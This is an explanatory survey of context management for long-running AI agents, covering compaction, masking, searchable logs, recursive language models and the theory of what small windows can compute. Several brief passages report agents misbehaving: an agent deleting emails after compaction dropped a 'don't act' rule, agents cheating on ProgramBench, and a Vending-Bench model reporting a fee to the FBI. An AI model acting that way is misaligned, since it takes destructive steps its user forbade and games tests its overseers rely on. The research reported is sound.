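An agent's trajectory can grow faster than a conversation, which is limited by how fast people type and read, because it also contains everything the agent's tools return. A single command can return a whole source file or a long test report. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software.

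Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) estimates that 20,000 tokens cover roughly 5 to 20 turns of the coding agent Pi, or 1,000 to 4,000 tokens per turn. At that rate, a million-token window fills up after 250 to 1,000 turns. The chats in LongMemEval average about 2,300 tokens per session, so one turn of coding can add as much text as a whole session of chat. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs on each of two recent tests, which allow six and ten hours, average several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can read at once.

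### Four remedies on one coding task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace the date library in a web shop and adds, "Don't change anything in the billing folder." The agent first runs the tests. The report lists three failures that were there before it started, one of them in a test called leap_invoice. A hundred steps later leap_invoice fails again, and the agent has to work out whether it caused the failure. With the full trajectory in the prompt, it can check the first report. Once the trajectory has outgrown the window, the outcome depends on how the software around the model handles old text:

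- Masking replaces old tool output with a short placeholder and keeps the agent's own words and actions. The first test report disappears. The agent still has the answer if it wrote at the time that leap_invoice was already failing. The developer's rule stays, because it is not tool output.
- Compaction replaces the older part of the trajectory with a summary. The summary may mention that some tests failed at the start without naming them, and it may omit the billing rule.
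- Notes in files remain outside the window. A list of known failures would settle the question, provided the agent thought of writing one and later reads it.
- A complete log keeps every message and tool result in a text file. Searching it for "leap_invoice" finds the original line. But the agent has no reason to search for the billing rule if nothing in its prompt suggests that such a rule exists.

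*Context Compaction Theory*, a mathematical treatment of the subject, states that whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. Agents keep notes and logs to get around this basic risk.

Pi compacts in three steps:

1. It sets aside roughly the last 20,000 tokens, which stay unchanged.
2. It sends everything older to a model in a separate request, with instructions to summarize the goal, the progress and the key decisions.
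3. It continues with the general instructions, the summary and the recent turns.

This makes later calls cheaper, but compaction is expensive. The new summary breaks the prompt cache, so the model has to process the summary and the recent turns from scratch. If an agent using Claude Fable 5.2 compacts the older 140,000 tokens of a 160,000-token trajectory into a 5,000-token summary, reading those older tokens in a new request costs $1.12 at Anthropic's prices. The next call costs 20 cents instead of 3 cents, and each call after that saves 2.7 cents. The agent has to make nearly 50 more calls before the savings cover these costs, even if writing the summary were free.

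### Hiding old output or summarizing it

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summarizing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Masking hid all tool output more than ten turns old. Summarizing condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The baseline kept the full history. The models had windows of 122,000 to a million tokens. The table gives the share of faults repaired and the average cost per fault.

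| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

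In the first four rows, the differences in repair rate are small enough to be due to chance, while the cost usually falls by half. Gemini with reasoning, however, did significantly worse with either kind of shortened history, and its repair rate fell nine points with summaries.

Summaries also made some agents work longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up. The right amount of history also depends on the surrounding software. In OpenHands, another coding agent, hiding everything older than ten turns hurt results badly, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers raised the limit to 58 turns. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, so ten turns contain less useful work.

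*Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, a September 2025 announcement from Anthropic, reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on an internal test of search tasks. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model keep notes in files, raised the gain to 39%. In a 100-turn web search test, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores. Some of the gain may come from agents finishing tasks that previously didn't fit in the window, rather than from agents performing better because they had less to read.

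A later Anthropic cookbook for developers describes clearing as suitable for results that the agent can fetch again. The agent can usually reread a source file, but it can't reproduce the first test report in the web shop because the code has changed since.

### More history on the same task

If the size of the context window limits agents, letting them keep more history should help. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine business, in which the agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The agent sees only the latest part of its history, 30,000 tokens in most runs, but it can write notes and search them. In additional runs of GPT-4o mini with 10,000 and 60,000 tokens of history, the agents with more history did worse. With five runs per setting and widely varying results, this is weak evidence that extra history does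 harm, but it does count against a large benefit.

Most of the collapses they describe began with a false belief. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived by that morning, and its attempt to stock the machine failed. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history had reached the limit. Across nine models, the day the history reached the limit was barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.17). Keeping notes didn't help either, as Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day but never retrieved it.

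Those models are old. Salle and colleagues did a similar experiment with models from 2026, changing the point at which compaction starts from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens while the agent software stayed the same. The tasks were long ones:

- PaperBench: write the code needed to reproduce a research paper
- ProgramBench: rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read
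- PostTrainBench: train a small language model

The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the lowest threshold, while no model averaged more than two compactions at the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, benefited from more history on PaperBench, where its score rose from 0.38 at a threshold of 160,000 tokens to about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Its score on ProgramBench hardly changed.

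Salle and colleagues explain the flat results by noting that an agent writing a program saves its work to disk as it goes, so it can reread the files after compaction. The goal is also fixed from the start. This explanation is convincing, but the experiment was small. It used three papers and a few programs, with two runs of each task per setting, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The PostTrainBench scores were too noisy to support any conclusion. The highest threshold was 380,000 tokens, so the test didn't cover the upper part of a million-token window.

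None of the other ways of compacting tried at 160,000 tokens beat an ordinary summary written by the model itself. Having the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries made little difference to Opus, but it lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18.

### When the question is about the trajectory itself

The vending machine and coding tests score the final result. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can answer questions about what happened along the way. Its main test has 2,496 questions, 12 for each trajectory. The trajectories average 57,000 tokens and come from six kinds of agent work: browsing the web, answering open questions with tools, querying databases, repairing software, playing games and controlling a simulated body. The questions cover what happened at a certain step, why an action was possible,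 what state something was in after several changes, and which of many details mattered.

Each memory system processed the whole trajectory before it received any questions. The table shows results with Qwen3 32B as the model.

| What the model used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AMA-Agent, the researchers' own system | 57.2% |
| Full history | 51.8% |
| Best existing memory systems (EMem and MemoRAG) | 46.1% |
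| Search by meaning | 42.3% |
| Search by shared words | 34.4% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% |

Using the full history worked better than every existing memory system, in some cases by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the systems being designed for conversation. Chat is full of repetition and small talk, so a summary can leave out a lot without much harm. In an agent's trajectory, however, almost any coordinate, table cell or error message may explain a later step.

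They tested this in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms and objects, by giving the model only the turns that contained the answer. The model answered 46% of questions correctly with the original text of those turns, and between 27% and 37% with the versions stored by four memory systems. When the systems also had to find the right turns, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%. So both storing and searching lose information. The model also often failed when given the original text, and no memory system can fix that.

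Memory methods that gave better answers about a trajectory also tended to help the agent perform better. Zhao and colleagues connected six memory methods to the same agent and had it play a text adventure. It succeeded in 47.5% of games with the full history, 37.5% with search by meaning and 30.0% with Mem0. On database tasks the order was similar but the gaps were smaller, and HippoRAG, an existing system, slightly outperformed the full history (23.8% against 23.5%).

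These results favor keeping the whole trajectory in the prompt as long as the model can use it. In a separate test with artificial trajectories, accuracy with the full history fell considerably beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's held steady up to 128,000. AMA-Agent stores a graph of which action caused which change, and when a first search by meaning isn't enough, it can follow links in the graph or search for keywords. But GPT-5.2, a stronger model, scored 72.3% on the main test from the full history alone, well above AMA-Agent with Qwen3 32B. The study didn't test AMA-Agent with GPT-5.2, so it remains unclear how much such a system adds to a strong model.

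### A complete log and a keyword search

A memory system can store the trajectory without rewriting it. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes GrepMem, which combines compaction with a plain text file of everything that has happened. It is named after grep, a program that finds the lines in a file that match a pattern. The agent works in a window of 32,768 tokens. When the window is nearly full, the agent summarizes its work and continues from the summary, and from then on it can search the file. The search returns matching lines with a little surrounding text, or just the number of matches.

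The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, separately with each of five ways of handling its history. In the recall test, ContextBench, the agent reads 33,000 to 968,000 tokens of records or service logs and only then receives 24 questions. For some it must give the exact value stored under a key, and for others it must find or count log entries. In a second test, the agent researches three questions at once in a collection of 100,000 documents. The last column covers a version of AMA-Bench in which the trajectory arrives piece by piece.

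| Method, after training | Exact values | Log entries | Three questions | AMA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history until the window is full | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| Summaries | 13.9% | 6.6% | 38.1% | 45.2% |
| Masking | 20.7% | 6.6% | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| Notes plus searchable history (MemGPT style) | 99.9% | 50.0% | 39.9% | 45.4% |
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.9% | 46.1% |

On ContextBench, a 9-billion-parameter model with a window of 32,768 tokens answered nearly every question about records up to 30 times that long. Summaries and masking were unlikely to work, since a short text can't preserve every value in a long list. The MemGPT-style agent, which also keeps the original messages, did slightly better than GrepMem on exact values but much worse on log entries, perhaps because GrepMem's search can count matches.

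Training explains only part of GrepMem's success on ContextBench. Before training, it scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on log entries. The 15% of training tasks that resembled ContextBench probably contributed to its improvement after training.

The gain on the three research questions is less secure than it looks in the table, because training made the agent that used summaries worse. Yang and colleagues emphasize that GrepMem beat summaries by 8.8 points after training. Before training, the agent that used summaries scored 45.2%, ahead of GrepMem (40.9%) and close to GrepMem's best result.

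Keeping the complete log made little difference on AMA-Bench. The methods scored within 1.2 points of one another, excluding the full history, which stops at the window's limit, and GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries. Yang and colleagues reason that many of these questions are about causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve. This is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' view that compression loses this kind of information.

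The two teams tested different methods under the same name. Mem0 and similar systems cut a trajectory into separate facts, whereas Yang and colleagues' agent was trained to write a continuous account of what it read. A continuous account may well keep causes and effects together. It is also possible that a 9-billion-parameter model fails on the harder questions whatever text it gets, which would hide any differences between the methods.

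Together, the studies indicate that when a later step depends on an exact detail, the original text has to be stored somewhere, but not necessarily in the window. On AMA-Bench, the systems that the full history outperformed had discarded or rewritten the original. Finding the detail by search also requires a suitable search term. In the web shop, "leap_invoice" is ideal, unlike the question "Why did the invoices change?" GrepMem acknowledges that keyword search may fail when the relevant text has no obvious pattern. On AMA-Bench, a single search with the question's own words scored only 34.4%. An agent that can read the results and try another pattern has a better chance.

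A log of the agent's history also adds little when the work itself is on disk. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. PaperBench scores stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

### Agents trained to work in small windows

Some researchers have trained models to work without a long window or a log. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a window of about 8,000 tokens: 1,024 for the question, 5,000 for the next piece of a document, 1,024 for its notes and 1,024 for its output. After each piece, the model replaces its notes with a new version, and at the end it answers from the notes alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer, so the model learns which details to keep.

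The test hides the passages needed to answer a question in a growing amount of other text. With its 8,000-token window, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.9% on documents of 3.5 million, which it read in about 700 pieces. A version of the same base model with a million-token window fell from 61.7% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000.

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents that search the web or shop online. After every step, the agent rewrites a short account of what it has found and what to do next, and the software deletes the earlier steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks with two questions and tested it on tasks with up to 16. On the 16-question tasks, it performed 3.5 times as well as a model twice its size without this training, and used 3.7 times less memory.

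In both experiments the model has the question before it starts reading, so it can safely discard anything irrelevant. On AMA-Bench, where the questions come after the reading, MemAgent scored 27.7% and MEM1 12.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Zhao and colleagues ran the methods on Qwen3 32B, apparently without the special training. Still, notes written for one question are a poor basis for answering another. A working agent falls between these two cases because it knows its task from the start but cannot foresee that leap_invoice will matter at step 100.

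### Rules that disappear in a summary

An agent may notice that it has lost a fact when it needs that fact, but it can keep working without a lost rule, so nothing alerts it to the loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after a Meta employee reported that an agent had deleted her email. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete and added the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." The context was compacted once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent the agent a scripted instruction to continue, which did not give it permission to delete anything.

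Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. This comparison is imperfect because the message to continue came only after compaction and may have encouraged the agent to act. A second comparison avoids this problem. With the same summaries and mailboxes, repeating the rule in that message reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the rule was therefore a large part of the problem, but the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the prompt.

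The researchers then inserted 15 different rules into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of them. Several things improved the odds:

- Length: in the tool-use sessions, retention was about 90% when the text was 10,000 tokens long and fell as it grew to 100,000.
- Position: models that write summaries usually kept a rule more often if it came late in the session.
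- Wording: calling the rule an important constraint helped somewhat.

Stronger models in real sessions lose fewer rules. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' instructions. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The billing rule belongs to the last group. A ban on touching a folder may exist only in the conversation, while a finished feature leaves traces in the code.

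ProgramBench runs show how these losses change over repeated compactions. The benchmark's prompt has three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though agents were told to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per compaction, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The average may rise partly because the later figures come only from the runs that compacted most often. Losing the rules can't explain why agents began to cheat in this test, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

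A larger window would postpone the problem, but a solution that uses fewer tokens already exists. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any lasting rules into a separate list, and attach that list to each summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules. In a test with two possible actions, it raised the share of choices that followed the rules from about 54%, little better than chance, to between 93% and 96%. The real coding sessions contained about six instructions each, so the list would usually take a few hundred tokens.

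### Lessons for later tasks

An agent starting its next job in the same web shop has little use for the history of leap_invoice, but it would benefit from a general lesson, such as recording which tests fail before changing anything. Whether such lessons help is a separate question from whether an agent can recall its current work, and Zhao and colleagues leave memory across tasks to future research.

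The strongest result in favor is ACE's large gain on AppWorld from its list of lessons, although the later comparison on small models was much less encouraging. Anthropic says its memory tool lets agents carry what they learn into later sessions, but its 39% figure doesn't distinguish between notes from earlier tasks and notes made during the current one.

When lessons help, they need little room. Capping ACE's list at 10,000 tokens, less than a fifth of an average AMA-Bench trajectory, did not hurt its performance on a financial test. Quality is the harder problem, because a wrong lesson affects every task that follows. In *Vending-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet once concluded that it would fail after ten days without sales, when the condition was ten days without paying the fee. If it had stored that as a lesson, every later run would have begun with the same mistake. A searchable log of all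 earlier attempts would let an agent check a lesson against what happened, but neither ACE's experiments nor GrepMem's tested such a log across tasks.

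## Tasks that can and cannot be done in pieces

Suppose a model's window holds only 20 of the tool library's 200 loans at a time. The model can still add up the fees by reading 20 loans, noting their total, dropping them, and adding the next 20 to the running total. After ten calls it has the answer. But it can't use the running total to find the fee for loan 137. A small window is therefore enough for some tasks and not for others, and we can use theory to determine fairly exactly which.

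### Summaries that can be merged

Database researchers call a summary like the running total mergeable. *Hillview* (2019), a paper on a spreadsheet for very large datasets, defines the term with two functions. One turns a dataset into a short summary, and the other combines two summaries. The method is mergeable if, for any two parts D₁ and D₂,

summarize(D₁ ⊎ D₂) = merge(summarize(D₁), summarize(D₂)),

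where ⊎ puts the parts together and keeps duplicates. Anyone who has the summaries of both parts can then compute the summary of the whole without going back to the data. Some examples:

- Maximum: keep the largest value from each part, and take the larger of the two.
- Count per label: keep one count for each label, and add them. For Banking-77 that means 77 numbers, however many questions there are.
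- Average: keep the sum and the number of items. The average alone is not enough. If two loans average $10 and eight average $20, all ten average $18, not $15.
- Second-smallest number: keep the two smallest from each part, since the answer may be the smallest number in its own part. This example comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*

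When a task can be done in pieces, the context window only needs room for a running summary and the next piece. This makes it simple to estimate what share of product reviews is positive. The model has to read every review, because no selection of them can settle the question, but it doesn't have to fit them all in the window at once.

Many short summaries of separate pieces of data can't be combined into an accurate summary of the whole. For example, the medians of 1, 2, 9 and 3, 4, 5 are 2 and 4, and the median of all six numbers is 3.5. The medians of 2, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4 are also 2 and 4, but the median of all six numbers is 3. No procedure that receives only the two medians can get both cases right. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) gives a similar example, a histogram whose bars each cover the same number of values. When the bars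 of two such histograms overlap, combining them accurately requires the original data.

### What a summary written in advance must contain

Suppose the library has n tools, each either in or out, and someone may later ask about any one of them. The record is n bits long, so there are 2ⁿ possible records, while a summary of m bits has only 2ᵐ possible values. If m is smaller than n, at least two different records share a summary. Those records differ on some tool, and a system that has only the summary gives the same answer about that tool in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A summary that always permits the right answer therefore needs at least n bits.

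A summary that only has to give the right answer about each tool 90% of the time still needs more than half of the n bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a 1,000-token summary holds at most 17,000 bits, too few for ten thousand random six-digit codes, which contain almost 200,000. Prose is far more predictable than random codes, so a summary can preserve much more of it.

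The bound applies only to what a system writes before it has the question. An outside log avoids this limit by keeping all n bits outside the window. Once the question arrives, the window has to hold only the question and the right entry, and identifying one entry in a log of a million entries takes only 20 bits. The system still needs a way to find that entry from the question, such as GrepMem's keyword search. If the question suggests no search term, the model can read the whole log in pieces, provided it can recognize the right entry when it sees it. Reading a million-token log in 20,000-token pieces takes 50 calls.

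Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what language models can compute in principle, reach a similar conclusion. They keep the model and its window fixed and change only the software that chooses what goes into the window:

- With summaries, the system reads the input once and has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is. It cannot check whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical, because it would have to remember all of the first one.
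- If the model's output joins the end of a queue that it will read later, memory grows in proportion to the input.
- If the model can read and write an outside store, the system can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

These proofs show what some suitable model could do with unlimited time, but not whether a real model would find the procedure. A longer window does add power when it is the only memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a model whose window is at least as long as the input can solve the same problems as a computer with memory proportional to the window's length.

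### Comparing every pair of records

Suppose the library wants to find people who registered twice. It has 10,000 member records, a model must compare every pair, and 1,000 records fit in the window. The application can divide them into 20 blocks of 500 and load two blocks at a time:

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 calls.

Any two records in different blocks appear together in the call that loads both blocks, and two records in the same block appear together in 19 calls. The task is still possible with the small window, but the model has to read each record 19 times.

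Comparing every pair of N records in a window that holds W of them takes k(k − 1)/2 calls, where k = 2N/W is the number of blocks. This is roughly 2N²/W² calls. Doubling the window would reduce the 190 calls to 45. If a record takes 100 tokens, one call containing all the records would cost about $8 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price, and the 190 calls would cost $152. Caching one block while loading the others after it in turn would reduce that to about $85, excluding any storage charge. Comparing larger groups costs much more, since comparing every set of three records would take about 4,500 calls, with 31 smaller blocks loaded three at a time.

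This arithmetic holds only if the model actually compares all of the roughly 500,000 pairs in each call. It is often better to have the model put each record into a standard form, which takes ten calls in total, and have an ordinary program compare the results. The standard form has to keep any detail the comparison depends on, such as a former surname.

### Where splitting goes wrong

Xu and colleagues separate three ways to lose accuracy when one model reads each piece and another combines the results. The pieces may depend on one another in ways that the partial answers don't convey. The models reading the pieces may make mistakes, which tend to increase with the length of a piece. And the final model may combine good partial answers badly. If each ρ is the share of the ideal score that survives, then

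ρ(system) = ρ(dependence) × ρ(combining) × ρ(reading).

With 0.9 for each, the system keeps 73% of the score.

One study tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens, split into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Splitting made little difference for looking up a value, and it worked better than reading everything at once for finding the k-th largest number, answering questions and summarizing. It failed when the model had to work out which character's name was missing from a script, since the clues may be scattered over many scenes. Overlapping the pieces by 1,000 tokens helped little.

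Xu and colleagues also prove that beyond some input length, weak models reading the input in pieces outperform a strong model reading it whole. The proof assumes that the strong model's losses grow faster than the length of the input. This described the models they tested fairly well, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on MRCR suggest that for some tasks, weak models may now outperform a strong model only at lengths beyond its context window.

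### Tasks that are hard even when everything fits

In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why models fail at some tasks on very short inputs. They imagine cutting the input at an arbitrary point. To answer, the model needs information from before the cut, and it can get that in two ways:

- It can use results it computed while reading the earlier part. These can't be tailored to what follows, because each token attends only to the tokens before it. The theory allows a bits of such results.
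- It can attend directly to earlier tokens, chosen in light of what came later. The theory allows b of them.

This model is called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. A problem is easy if fixed values of a and b are enough for every input length and every position of the cut, and hard if a or b must grow with the input.

| Problem | What must cross the cut |
|---|---|
| Find the item at a given position | 1 token |
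| Check whether two strings are identical | 1 bit and 1 token |
| Decide whether ones outnumber zeros | about log₂ n bits |
| Decide whether a path connects two points | an amount that grows with the number of links |

A model with the full text in its window can find an item by attending to the one relevant token, much as an agent looks up an entry in a log. A summary written in advance would need n bits to support the same lookup.

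The result for the majority problem is more surprising, because each piece can be summarized by two counts, which can then be added. For 200 digits, only about eight bits of information must pass from one piece to the other. Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 100 examples of each problem at each length. Most models did well on the easy problems at every length, but majority was one of three hard problems on which no model without written reasoning beat random guessing at a length of 200. With hotel reviews, models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive, although a baseline model could judge each review correctly.

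So a task that is hard to do all at once can be easy in pieces. Written reasoning lets a model work in pieces within one call, for example by keeping a running count. The paper proves that any solvable problem can be split into enough written steps that each one needs only two bits and three tokens. Ordinary models limited to about 250 words of reasoning improved modestly. OpenAI's o3, which had no limit, did extremely well and sometimes used more than 10,000 reasoning tokens.

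Reasoning tokens also take up room in the context window. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that, under the same theoretical model, majority and path-finding require reasoning that grows at least in proportion to the input. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly linearly with the input, Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more, and performance fell substantially when the reasoning budget was too small. If such a task needed one reasoning token per input token, GPT-6 Astra could not do it in one call on a full window, because it can write at most 128,000 tokens.

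The theory is also consistent with the evidence that models classify by looking up similar demonstrations. A lookup needs no more bandwidth with a thousand examples than with ten, although more examples make it more accurate. The explanation remains a hypothesis. Schnabel and colleagues don't know what causes the low limit. Their theory also assumes that a model has unlimited computing power on either side of the cut, so a real model may fail even on an "easy" problem.

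### Recursive Language Models

The method of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leaves it to the model to decide how to divide its input. It works like this:

1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session, and tells the model how long it is and how to access it.
2. The model writes code to search the input or print parts of it, and sees a shortened version of the output.
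3. Its code can call a language model on any slice, inside a loop if necessary, and store the replies in variables.
4. The model returns an answer, or names the variable that contains it.

The main model's window holds its own code and some short outputs, so the input can be far longer than the window. The answer can also be longer than the model could write in one reply.

The main experiments used four tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software projects. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions whose answers are spread across several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the model must sort short questions, sometimes thousands of them, into six types and then compare the counts. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must list every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions.

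The table shows scores out of 100 and average cost per question with GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 tokens of input. The recursive version sent its sub-calls to the cheaper GPT-5 mini. OpenCode is a coding agent that could open the input as a file. Its costs are not available.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | OpenCode with a file | Recursive, no sub-calls | Recursive, one level |
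|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0, $0.13 | 58.0, $1.31 | 64.0 | 58.0, $0.18 | 62.0, $0.11 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5, $0.57 | 94.0 | 88.0, $0.44 | 91.3, $0.99 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0, $0.14 | 46.0, $0.13 | 52.0 | 36.0, $0.37 | 56.0, $0.43 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1, $0.16 | 0.1, $0.13 | 4.8 | 43.9, $0.69 | 58.0, $0.33 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the benefit came from keeping the input outside the context window. An ordinary coding agent given the input as a file did slightly better than the recursive system, and sub-calls added only a few points. These tasks depend on finding a few relevant passages.

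Sub-calls helped more on tasks where the answer depends on nearly every line. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing, although the input filled only about an eighth of its window. The recursive system scored 58.0, and 76.0 when sub-calls could make further sub-calls, up to three levels. With only 20 questions in OOLONG-Pairs and 50 in OOLONG, small differences mean little, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

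On OOLONG, the recursive system cost three times as much as GPT-5 alone. Zhang and colleagues describe its cost as comparable to that of other methods, which is true of only some comparisons. The typical run was cheap, but a few very long ones raised the average. Qwen3-Coder, the other main model, sometimes made thousands of sub-calls for a simple task.

One of its runs on OOLONG-Pairs, which cost $1.12, shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. The model had smaller calls label the questions in batches of 100, and found 131 users who met the condition. A few lines of code then produced all 8,515 pairs, so the model never had to compare users two at a time. But the model then checked the result, repeated the whole process five times, and finally wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning the stored list.

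### Replications and rival methods

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other models, using a one-needle search and OOLONG inputs of 1,000 to 65,000 tokens. Each condition had 20 questions, each run once.

| Test and model | Alone | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Needle, Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
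| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek's gain on OOLONG is misleading because it starts from a score of zero, which the model got after finding the answers but writing long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi K2, which could do the task by reading the text directly, did much worse with recursion. Recursion was also slow: DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a needle without it, 89 seconds with one level and 345 with two. Zhang and colleagues' own system made its calls one after another, and they expect parallel calls to be much faster. Wang's inputs were also fairly short, and in the original experiments GPT-5 benefited consistently only above about 16,000 tokens.

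*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) attributes most of the gain from recursive language models to handling the text through code rather than to recursion. On inputs of 131,000 tokens or more, a version that revised its own programs but made no sub-calls could match or beat the recursive version in less time. This explanation fits the results on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, but it fits less well with those on OOLONG, where GPT-5 using code without sub-calls did worse than GPT-5 alone.

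Sub-calls may work better when they go to complete agents. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), a main agent writes a script that starts many other agents, each with its own files and tools. On 199 OOLONG questions with inputs of up to four million tokens, GPT-5 scored 81.36% with this design, up from 71.75% with the coding agent Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.77% with the same design.

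Summarizing is still a strong method for research questions. *Context Language Models* compares models that edit their own context with several other methods. With a 32,000-token window, the self-editing models scored 59.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. Ordinary Codex-style summarizing came second at about 53%, ahead of recursive language models.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that, for a given window size, no method confined to a single sequence of text can do more than summarizing, one level of recursion can match summarizing, and deeper recursion can do more. GPT-5's results on OOLONG-Pairs fit this, but Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek and Kimi K2 often did worse with more levels. Qwen3-Coder made many programming errors, and each level gave it more chances to make them. The proof also allows an enormous number of steps, and it shows a saving in the space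 needed for working notes. Each call must still fit all the text that it has to read together.

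## Storing what was learned in weights or internal state

Logs, notes and running totals store what a system has learned as text, so a model has to read it again whenever a task requires it. Training can instead put the information into the model's weights, or into the numbers the model computes as it reads, so that it takes up little or no room in the prompt. Most experiments test whether this saves tokens without losing accuracy. People who hold the weights view also hope it can give a model skills that it can't get from reading.

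### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the datasets they had used for long prompts, in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all seven billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them fixed and trains a small correction. If a layer's weights form a table W with m rows and k columns, the corrected layer uses

W + AB,

where A has m rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, the correction takes about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

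With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never matched long prompts, even when it had more examples. Full fine-tuning usually reached the highest accuracy, but only with far more examples than fit in the context window. On Clinic-150, which has the most categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting at the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues think training a classifier with many categories takes more data.

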